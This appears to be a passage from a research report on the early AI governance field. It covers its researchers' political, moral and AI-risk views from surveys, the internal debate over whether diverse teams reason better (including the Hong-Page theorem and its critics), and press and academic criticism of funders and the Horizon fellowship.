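When critics call the founding cohort alike in outlook, they may mean that its members shared the same politics, moral theory or beliefs about AI. People can share one of these without sharing the others. A socialist and a libertarian can both be utilitarians, and two utilitarians can disagree about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The EA Survey has figures on politics and morality, but only for the effective altruism movement as a whole. Several surveys of the field's own researchers cover their beliefs about AI.

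### Party politics

In the 2024 EA Survey, 70 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right or centre-right. Another 7.3 per cent chose "libertarian". The share on the left or centre-left was 72 per cent in 2019 (Dullaghan) and about 77 per cent in 2022 (Sleegers and Moss, *EA Survey 2022*).

Left-leaning respondents have been moving towards the centre. The centre-left's share has grown steadily, and the share choosing plain "left" fell between 2022 and 2024. The shift seems to come mostly from people changing how they describe themselves, not from people leaving. The survey team identified 228 people who chose "left" in 2022 and gave their politics again in 2024, and 61 of them had moved to the centre-left. Only seven of 292 people on the centre-left had moved the other way. One reader suspected that left-wing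 members had quit over the movement's recent scandals, but about 77 per cent of left-wing respondents were missing from the 2024 data, compared with 74 per cent of centrists.

University teachers are a better comparison group than the general public, since most effective altruists have degrees and many work in research. Shaw and Siddiqi (2026), in *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?*, reviewed 24 American studies for Heterodox Academy, an organisation concerned with the range of opinion in universities. The table compares two of the larger surveys they cover with the figures for effective altruists.

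| Group | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2019 | 72% | – | Just over 3% |
| EA Survey, 2022 | About 77% | – | 2.9% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 70% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| US university teachers, 2016–17 | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Teachers at 55 elite private and leading state universities, 2024 | 59% | 18% | 16% |

The movement's left-wing share is only about ten points higher than the teachers', and close to the 68 per cent that another survey found among social scientists at research universities. The right-wing shares differ more. The 2024 EA Survey had almost 16 people on the left for each one on the right, compared with five among university teachers in 2016–17. Some of that gap may come from the survey's "libertarian" option. If every libertarian had chosen "right", the right-wing share would have been 11.8 per cent, about the same as among the teachers.

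Political views also vary with age and type of university. UnHerd (2023) reports that 67 per cent of first-year students at highly selective American colleges were liberal or left-wing, against 27 per cent at the least selective. Effective altruists therefore look much like the young people at the elite universities where the movement recruits. The comparison is loose, because only 39 per cent of respondents in 2019 lived in the United States, and "left" means different things in different countries.

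Readers of the 2022 results argued over why there were so few conservatives. One, who identified as centre-right and libertarian, wrote that many people would take an equally large imbalance in race or sex as evidence of discrimination. Another thought that "left" was mainly a label educated city professionals give themselves, and that the movement's real politics were liberal and technocratic. The survey team pointed to differences in exposure, since about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism. That can explain only a small part of the gap, because exposure alone would produce roughly two people on the left for each one on the right, and in 2022 there were about 26.

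These figures may not hold for AI governance. LessWrong, the discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, has a different political mix. In its *2022 Survey Results*, 33.9 per cent of those who gave their politics were libertarian and 27.3 per cent liberal, though only about 165 people answered the question. An institute that recruited from both LessWrong and effective altruism could have had noticeably more libertarians than the EA Survey suggests.

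### Moral theory and the long-term future

Effective altruists are more alike in moral theory than in politics. In 2019, 80.7 per cent of survey respondents chose consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results. Most of them chose its utilitarian form, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing. Dullaghan offered four moral views without defining them, so respondents may have understood the labels differently. About 86 per cent of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious in 2019, and about 80 per cent were in 2022.

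Utilitarianism makes AI a priority only when combined with other premises. The usual argument relies on expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or pay for work that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so the second option saves 8,000 lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly make no difference. If another 10 trillion people will eventually live if humanity survives, counting each of them equally adds 10 million expected lives, far more than the 1,000 saved for certain. AI became the priority for people who accepted this reasoning and also thought that AI was one of the likelier causes of extinction and that early work could reduce the danger.

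A utilitarian can reject several of these steps. It is hard to know whether a project lowers a risk by one in a million or not at all, and some people would not give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a huge one. The movement was divided. In 2022, 46 per cent of respondents agreed that our effect on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 per cent disagreed. Most respondents (66 per cent) were comfortable supporting projects with a small chance of a high impact, but only 37 per cent endorsed being "roughly risk-neutral" if that made them more likely to have no impact, and 41 per cent rejected it.

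*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, found that respondents were still split into two camps on longtermism and that average support for it had fallen very slightly. Support for prioritising AI risk kept rising, however, and 35 per cent called it a top priority in 2024, compared with 30 per cent for global health and poverty. One reader asked why anyone would class AI risk as a longtermist cause, when many people expect the danger within ten years. In the example above, the 8,000 expected lives of people alive today already outweigh the 1,000 certain ones. The survey team replied that prioritising AI risk and supporting longtermism still tend to go together, since people who rated AI highly also wanted almost twice as large a share of resources to go to longtermist causes.

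The movement's attitude to experts bears more directly on critics' claims about missing expertise. In 2022 only 23 per cent of respondents thought the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and 46 per cent disagreed. Ballan notes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that in 2024 people who favoured deferring tended to give AI risk a lower priority. This makes sense because most experts did not treat AI as a threat to humanity in the movement's early years. But people willing to reject expert opinion on that question may also be slower to consult experts on others, such as how a regulator works.

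### Beliefs about AI among the field's researchers

The best evidence from the founding period is a survey that Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran in August 2020. They approached 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, including staff at FHI, CSER, CSET and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 per cent, and the mean was 23 per cent because some respondents gave much higher figures.

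The median was not especially extreme. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the results, cites a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which ordinary technical AI researchers gave estimates of around 7 per cent and people in more speculative fields around 20 per cent. The questions were not identical, so small differences mean little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) shows the range of opinion in the wider AI field by contrasting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. People who agree with LeCun have little reason to work on preventing catastrophe, so the governance field was likely to lack them.

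Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked respondents to imagine that a catastrophe had happened and to say what had probably caused it. They offered five scenarios:

- a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- many AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people actually want
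- a war that AI makes worse
- deliberate misuse

The median probability for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, with 20 per cent for "other scenarios", but individual answers varied far more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, while 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less. This disagreement matters for policy, because a treaty that makes war less likely might do nothing about a system with the wrong goals. Respondents had little confidence in their own answers. Since entering the field, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario, the central story of the Bostrom book that had drawn many people to the subject.

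A smaller survey in May 2021 found less agreement among safety researchers than one insider had expected. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on technical AI safety, had predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a more than 10 per cent chance of unsolved technical problems permanently and drastically reducing the value of the future. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description did. Estimates of the risk of harm from AI systems that do not do what the people deploying them want averaged about 80 per cent among MIRI staff and about 21 per cent among OpenAI staff, though very few people from either organisation replied.

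There is less evidence from those years about when researchers expected advanced AI. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave the year by which they thought there was an even chance that AI could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and half fell between 2031 and 2036. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. They disagreed much more about danger than about timing, even though, as one critic pointed out, the organisers had invited people partly because they held similar views.

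There was very broad agreement on what AI companies should do. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, summarises the findings of GovAI's 2023 expert survey on safety practices. The named participants include Dafoe, Trager, Barnhart, Shevlane and other members of the founding cohort. On average across the practices, 85.2 per cent agreed that companies should adopt them and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Nearly everyone supported testing models for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit them. The most disputed practice was a rule against releasing models much more capable than any existing one, which 16.2 per cent opposed.

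The wording made agreement easier. One statement says that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and another calls for "appropriate" restrictions on who can use a model. Two people could endorse both and still disagree about whether a particular model was dangerous enough to justify a pause. Most of the statements are also about what companies should do, and few cover what governments should require or how states should deal with one another.

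Researchers were much less sure about those larger questions. When MichaelA and MaxRa surveyed the field in 2022, they described "limited strategic clarity" as a key bottleneck. They asked respondents for a "theory of victory", or overall plan for handling transformative AI, which suggests that the field had no common programme. By 2026, beliefs about timing also divided people over priorities. Respondents who expected advanced AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of AI systems seizing control, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

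### Joining with these views or acquiring them

People in a community may share a view because those who already held it were more likely to join (selection) or because the community changed their minds (persuasion). The careers of early researchers include examples of both. Dafoe was interested in AI long before he worked on it, while O'Keefe turned to AI policy on the advice of 80,000 Hours.

The best evidence of persuasion is in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. Of 1,944 respondents, 42 per cent said they now favoured a different cause than when they joined effective altruism. Most of those who switched had moved away from global poverty, and just over half had moved towards the long-term future. Among everyone who put the long-term future first, 55 per cent had changed cause since joining. The rest already favoured it when they joined, so selection mattered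 as well. These figures rely on people's recollections, and events such as AlphaGo's victory may have done more to change their minds than other members did.

In every survey, the most engaged members give AI a higher priority. Persuasion could explain this, but so could retention, because members who already prioritise AI may be more likely to stay. Suppose 100 people join, 40 of them longtermists, and nobody changes their mind. If 30 of the longtermists and 20 of the others are still active five years later, longtermists will have gone from 40 to 60 per cent of the group. There is some reason to suspect such an effect, since Sleegers and Moss (2023) found in *EA Survey 2022*, a companion report on satisfaction and retention, that people who favoured longtermist causes were happier with the community.

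University Post's *Academics are left-wing for a reason, study shows* reports that Neil Gross and Catherine Cheng concluded that academia mainly attracts people who are already on the left. Selection is probably even stronger at an institute that asks applicants about existential risk, because it can reject those who don't share its concern.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to ask people the same questions before they join the field, soon afterwards and again some years later, even if they have left. The EA Survey team did part of this when it followed respondents' politics from 2022 to 2024. In AI governance, fellowship applicants would be a good group to follow. An institute could record every applicant's estimate of AI risk and preferred policies, then two or three years later compare the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If views had converged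 only among those accepted, the institute would have good evidence that working in the field had changed people's minds.

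## Whether a more varied group would reason better: the debate of 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, several people in or near effective altruism argued that a shared background or outlook makes a research group's work worse. They wrote about either existential risk research or the whole movement, both of which included AI governance. Some of them relied on a mathematical theorem about teams of problem-solvers.

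### Three critiques from inside the movement

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER, who both worked in the field, criticised what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. This approach combines a strong form of longtermism with total utilitarianism, which also counts the wellbeing of people who might one day exist, and transhumanism, the view that moving beyond the present human form is valuable. On Bostrom's original definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

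Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these views, citing a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that most effective altruists hold. They add that values affect which remedies researchers consider. For example, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* treats AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, but recommends research on safe AI over delaying or stopping AI development. Cremer and Kemp also expect a varied group to be more accurate, citing the theorem and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses it to defend democracy.

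They propose studying the likelihood of catastrophe separately from the ethics of the far future, recruiting people with different values and beliefs, and putting policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. Their complaint that analytic moral philosophers dominated the top of the field is truer of FHI than of GovAI.

In *Red-teaming contest*, four members of the movement's group in Wellington, New Zealand, drew on evidence from global health (TheOtherHannah, TJPHutton and colleagues, 2022). They argue that people who know a community from the inside can better see why its members turn down a useful service. In October 2021, 49 per cent of Māori had received two doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with 72 per cent of everyone eligible. The government had begun giving Māori health providers more money that August, and over the following months vaccinations of Māori rose twice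 as fast as the national figure. Some of that difference is unsurprising, since a larger share of Māori were still unvaccinated.

Their other main example is GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. A survey it funded in Ghana and Kenya found that people there valued preventing a death 1.7 times as highly as GiveWell's median staff member did, though the survey had serious flaws. TheOtherHannah and colleagues wanted GiveWell to set a date for better research on this, and they wanted funders to support new charities and choose grantmakers in more countries. They rated the harm from low geographic diversity as medium, and only for causes other than the long-term future. But they suggested that policy on advanced AI may need the support of citizens and officials in many countries. If so, someone who knows the Indian civil service could help as the Māori providers did, by explaining why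 a proposal would fail there.

The longest critique was *Doing EA Better*, which about ten effective altruists published anonymously in January 2023. Most of them worked on existential risk. Drawing on research into collective intelligence, the paper argued that a community's judgement depends more on its make-up and habits than on how rational its individual members are. It described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties or thirties who had studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. The EA Survey supports much of this description, but the paper also called him "politically centrist", whereas most respondents lean left.

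They mainly criticised the term "value-aligned", which is supposed to describe someone who wants to do the most good. They wrote that in practice it meant accepting a whole package of views, including utilitarianism and longtermism, and that employers and funders often preferred inexperienced people who accepted the package to outside experts who did not. They also thought that members kept quiet about deep disagreements because so few funders paid for the work. As an example, they reported that senior figures had tried to stop the publication of *Democratising Risk*, largely for fear of offending funders. Much of this rests on anonymous personal accounts, and they gave no hiring figures.

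They wanted institutions to select for variety in academic discipline, profession, personal background, and philosophical and political belief. They said employers should stop requiring involvement in effective altruism and should actively seek people with unorthodox views. They also proposed giving members more say over strategy and funding, for instance through randomly chosen assemblies. The next day Young (2023), in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, suggested listing every proposed reform separately so that readers could vote on each one. Young reasoned that a small core of people ran the movement, and that a short list with clear support would be more likely to persuade them than a long essay.

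### The Hong and Page result

The theorem comes from Hong and Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They found that a team picked at random from a varied pool of problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individuals. This happens, they argued, because the best individuals in a large pool tend to resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

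A "problem-solver" in the theorem is a fixed rule that takes one possible solution and returns another. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sets out the assumptions in full. The main ones are:

- Everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and exactly one solution is best.
- No two solutions are equally good.
- A solver never makes a solution worse.
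- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the group is short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has the highest average score.
- Solvers take turns, each starting from the last one's result, until nobody can improve it.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of each solver.

A small example from Romaniega shows how the result works. Suppose a team must improve a draft law, and the four possible drafts, A to D, are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ann can turn A into B and C into D. Ben can only turn B into C, and Cara can only turn A into B. The table shows the score each team reaches from each starting draft.

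| Team | From A | From B | From C | From D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Ben | 25 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 68.75 |
| Cara | 50 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 68.75 |
| Ann and a copy of Ann | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Ben and Cara | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 81.25 |
| Ann and Cara | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Ann and Ben | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ann is the best individual, but Ben and Cara together beat two Anns, because a second Ann gets stuck where the first one does. Cara adds nothing to Ann, even though they are different people, because Ann can already do everything Cara can. Ben helps Ann because he can improve draft B and she can't. The best pair is Ann and Ben, which includes the best individual, so the example gives no reason to pass over able people.

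### Thompson's objections and the replies

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The error arises when two solutions are equally good, because a solver can then move the group from one to the other without improving anything. Thompson gave a case in which the whole pool did no better than its best member. Assuming no two solutions have the same value fixes this error.

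The charge of triviality is more serious. Thompson imagines a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. The organiser throws the die fifty times to pick a random team, which will almost certainly include all six solvers. The organiser then throws it 10,000 times to form a crowd and picks the best fifty members. About 1,667 of the crowd will be copies of the best solver, so the "best" team will be fifty copies of that solver. By assumption, all six solvers together always find the answer and the best solver alone sometimes fails. The random team therefore wins, but only because it contains all six solvers, including the best one. Real job applicants are not copies of one another, so an employer learns nothing from this about whom to hire.

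Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation in which ten random solvers beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but disagreed about the cause. The teams she chose to be as different as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues defend part of the original work. They point out that the problem with ties is easy to fix, and that some varied teams regularly do better than random ones, which contradicts Thompson's explanation. They repeated the simulation on 1,000 different problems. Each problem was a circle of 2,000 possible answers with random scores from 1 to 100, and each solver searched by jumping forward three fixed distances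 in turn. Teams of nine random solvers averaged 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best, and won 97.6 per cent of the time.

However, Grim and colleagues doubt that the "best" solvers were experts. Because the scores were random, jumps that worked well on one problem were no more likely than others to work on the next, so the top solvers were mostly lucky. A real expert on fuel efficiency can judge both this year's cars and next year's. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring answers similar scores, so that skill carried over between problems, teams of experts usually beat the more varied teams. The outcome also depended on how the teams worked together and how many methods were available.

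*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when. The critics therefore have a plausible mechanism but can't claim that it holds in general. Cremer and Kemp went too far when they wrote, seven years after Thompson's article, that gains from diversity "trump" gains from individual accuracy.

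### Different methods and different people

The solvers in the model differ only in how they search; they have no age, sex or nationality. Page, in *Making the Difference*, similarly attributes the benefits of a varied team to combining different tools. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people use "diversity" for several things with separate justifications, and that confusing them leads to bad inferences. Someone who cites the theorem to argue for hiring more women or more Africans has to show that the new recruits would bring methods or knowledge the team lacks.

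In *Doing EA Better*, a group of critics called for diversity "along essentially all dimensions". One reader checked a source they cited and found that the passage referred only to diversity in knowledge and ways of thinking. The reader suggested that a team designing a malaria net would do better with a materials scientist and an epidemiologist than with two materials scientists. Age or culture would matter where it brought relevant knowledge, such as what old people could contribute to the design of a nursing home. The critics replied that their broader claim came from a book they had linked beside that source.

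Meta-analyses of work teams, which pool the results of many separate studies, support a similar distinction. They generally find that teams with a mix of job-related backgrounds, such as training or professional function, perform slightly better. Differences in age, sex and ethnicity have an average effect close to zero, though the effect varies from team to team. These studies mostly cover ordinary workplaces, where managers can judge results within months or years, so they are weak evidence about a field whose main predictions may take decades to test.

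*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that the value of diversity also depends on the task. Diversity tends to matter more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, while ability usually matters more for hard technical problems. AI governance includes both kinds of work. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive should benefit from a wide range of forecasters. An institute that wants to know whether an English court would enforce the Windfall Clause would do better to ask one good commercial barrister than ten people with varied backgrounds and no legal training.

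The theorem assumes that everyone can see immediately whether a new solution is better, but governance researchers often cannot tell whether one strategy for advanced AI is better than another. *Doing EA Better* treats this lack of feedback as a reason for more variety, because researchers who all share a mistake are unlikely to discover it from results. That is a reasonable argument for pursuing several approaches, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

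The model also assumes that everyone has the same goal. Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about which futures are good, so they cannot use the theorem to settle that disagreement. Their better argument for including more people in such decisions is that those who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. This argument would hold even if a varied group were no more accurate. But it more directly supports giving the public power over policy than changing who works at a research institute.

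### Hiring for shared values

Defenders of shared-values hiring could accept most of this. The reader who checked the sources in *Doing EA Better* also found that, according to one of them, commitment to group goals is important for varied people to work together. The reader argued that institutions needed people with both the right commitment and unusual knowledge, and were struggling to find them. Critics therefore had to show that employers were striking the wrong balance between commitment and knowledge.

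Suppose 2,000 lawyers have the specialist knowledge an institute needs, and one in ten would consider changing jobs. That leaves 200 candidates. If the institute also requires them to regard existential risk as the world's most important problem, and one in 100 does, only two remain. A looser requirement, such as a willingness to work seriously on the safety of advanced AI, might leave 50. The shortage is real, but its size depends heavily on how the employer defines commitment.

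The two sides were closer on this than they sounded. *Doing EA Better* accepts that colleagues need some shared beliefs, and it recommends hiring outsiders "providing that they care about doing the most good", which is itself a test of values. The dispute was over how much else an employer should require. A shared goal helps when a small team has to choose its next project or a junior researcher works with little supervision. It is harder to see why a competition law specialist would need to be a utilitarian to explain how a regulator might treat an agreement between AI companies.

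The reader also suggested institutions could consult outsiders without hiring them, and thought "who does EA talk to" mattered more than who belonged to the movement. Consultation is cheap and suits questions that staff already know they can't answer. It works less well when no staff member realises there is a question, as happened with competition law and the Windfall Clause.

The field's small size strengthens the case for choosing new colleagues carefully. In a core team as small as GovAI's, each appointment added or left out a whole area of knowledge. A random choice could easily have brought in another Cara, who differs from Ann but adds nothing to what Ann can do. The most useful recruit for such a team is an able person who can make progress where the present staff get stuck, and an employer can look for that directly.

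Like-minded teams may also be good for a field. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated people solving problems in a network and found that groups whose members had similar knowledge did best in the long run. Different groups preserved different ideas, so the network as a whole stayed varied. Mixing people within each group worked better for abilities. On this model, an institute of like-minded researchers does little harm if researchers at other institutes think differently. The early AI governance institutes were poorly placed to benefit because they shared a main funder, recruited through the same movement and in some cases employed the same people.

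## Criticism from journalists and scholars outside the field, 2022 to 2025

People in or near effective altruism wrote most of the early criticism of the field, including *Democratising Risk*. Journalists and academics with no stake in the movement began criticizing the field in late 2022. They focused more on who was paying for the field's newcomers, and how much influence those newcomers had, than on whether a diverse group reasons better.

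### FTX, ChatGPT and the demand for advisers

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. In 2022 FTX's charitable arm set up the Future Fund, which gave money to the movement's causes, including work on the risks of AI. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund dissolved, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fraud damaged the reputation of the movement that had supplied many of the field's recruits, though it had nothing to do with AI research. Almost a year after the bankruptcy, a Politico reporter still described effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried".

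In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview by Justin Hendrix (2024), the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed recalled that she started studying the AI safety community while Bankman-Fried was still on the rise, because his donations could give a small, close-knit group much more influence. She asked her co-authors why the research would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, but the community grew instead.

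OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Politicians soon wanted advice on advanced AI, which few people outside the field had spent years studying. When the United States and Britain set up government institutes to test AI models, they hired well-known safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Hendrix recounts that at one of the US Senate's forums on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, went round the room asking guests for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

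It is harder to say how far this attention changed policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that the Senate working group's AI plan, published in May 2024, made headlines for its focus on innovation but also had a section on guarding against risks. Frazier takes that section as a sign of the AI safety community's political relevance.

### Gebru on the donors

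Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, published the essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* in WIRED on the day ChatGPT came out. She examined the movement's wealthy backers, including Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz, and the AI research they supported. Gebru argued that their money had directed attention towards an imagined all-purpose AI and away from people whom existing systems were harming.

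The essay is about donors and ideas, so it is only indirect evidence about the people the money brought in, who may not share the donors' motives. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the Future Fund's money went to computer science professors to free them from teaching for a semester, and that the professors thought of it as just another grant. Ahmed had also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

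Gebru later developed the argument with Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent ten years in the movement. They grouped effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism and several related ideologies, and traced the leading AI companies back to these ideologies. Torres told Hendrix that this vision of the future came "almost entirely" from white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley. But Torres also said that many of the companies' employees either reject the ideologies or do not know of the connection.

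Gebru's claim about priorities is difficult to test, because nobody knows what researchers would have done without the donations. Roytburg and Miller counted about as many papers on ethics as on safety at AI conferences, so work on present harms did not disappear there. Gebru could answer that there would have been more of it without the donations, or that legislators pay little attention to conference papers.

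### Politico and the Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to spend a fixed term in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. It grew out of Open Philanthropy, which set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to the funder until they could set up their own legal entity, and that even then the funder took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, had been a doctoral scholar at GovAI, which linked the programme directly to the founding cohort. The programme also gave newcomers a way to follow the advice in Flynn's 2017 post to seek US government positions.

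In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the programme based on documents and interviews. Politico found that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. The table shows the fellows it identified in Congress and how each office replied.

| Office | Fellow | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | AI fellow, photographed at a closed Senate forum on AI | Always works under senior aides and legislative staff |
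| Senator Mike Rounds | AI fellow, photographed at the same forum | None |
| Senator Todd Young | Biosecurity fellow | Has "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | AI fellow who came directly from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was helping with a plan to license AI companies |
| House Science Committee | AI fellow | Works under the direction of policy staff |
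| Senate Commerce Committee | AI fellow, since hired full-time | Worked largely on a law funding chips and science |

Heinrich, Rounds and Young were Schumer's main allies on AI legislation, so these placements were important. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET.

Politico established where fellows worked and who paid them. It reported nothing else about their careers except the one fellow's job at OpenAI, and it included none of the fellows' own opinions. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described the wider network as "so homogenous in their ideology", but the investigation included no survey or count of fellows' views. Zwetsloot said that fellows disagreed about whether AI threatened human survival and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.

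The best evidence against Zwetsloot's account is a recruitment document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By the time of the investigation, Horizon's fellowship page no longer mentioned the funder's interests.

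Someone can be interested in catastrophic risks without thinking them likely, so the document does not prove that anyone rejected sceptics. It may still have affected who applied. A specialist in biased hiring software, for example, might have read the passage and decided the programme was not meant for them. Politico did not have the applicant records that would show whether this happened.

The evidence that fellows influenced laws is weaker than the evidence of where they worked. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress. This describes what the job might include, and Politico did not trace any bill provision to a particular fellow. Its clearest example of lobbying involved Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who was not a Horizon fellow. He shared a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI with about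 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND said the proposal was confidential because it was unfinished, and that its funders could not influence its conclusions.

Several critics suspected a financial motive. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", and pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, for instance, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy, and Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. The industry also had no single position for fellows to promote. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, while Jack Clark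 of Anthropic opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a nominally separate foundation. His objection does not depend on anyone's motives, because a senator who knows who pays an adviser can take that into account. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

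Supporters and critics agreed that the programme had placed so many fellows mainly because Congress and the agencies were badly short of staff who understood technology. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work there temporarily. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists did not overpower them, and hoped that programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. He and Levine pointed out that other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, paid for congressional technology fellows.

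This is a good answer to the charge that Horizon forced its fellows on Congress. An office with no AI specialist had good reason to accept one at no cost, and Horizon said it did not direct fellows to particular offices. But the shortage doesn't explain why so many of the specialists came through one funder's network. People who worried more about discrimination and privacy were slower to organise. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups held a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights, but Raji thought these groups were far behind in money and influence.

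The investigation also changed the criticism. Commenters on Flynn's post had worried that the field knew too little about government. Critics now objected to how some of its recruits had reached Congress, where they were gaining that knowledge. Both complaints can be fair, since a fellow may learn how a committee works and also make its members more interested in the funder's priorities. Conservative critics began raising the question of influence in 2025.

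Other journalists dropped some of the detail when they repeated the story. Lazzaro (2023), in the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Politico's article did not use the word "covertly", although one person it quoted called the network "hidden". Lazzaro also left out Horizon's name, its part in running the fellowship and its replies, so readers could easily have thought that the funder placed its own staff in Senate offices.

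### The First Monday study

Ahmed's research led to *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the most systematic outside account of how the community recruits. Ahmed wrote it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, lists all four as Ahmed's colleagues. The online journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024 in a special issue titled *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*.

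The study is an ethnography, which means that the researchers examined a community through its everyday practices. They chose four kinds of activity:

- career advice and discussion on web forums
- forecasts about AI
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

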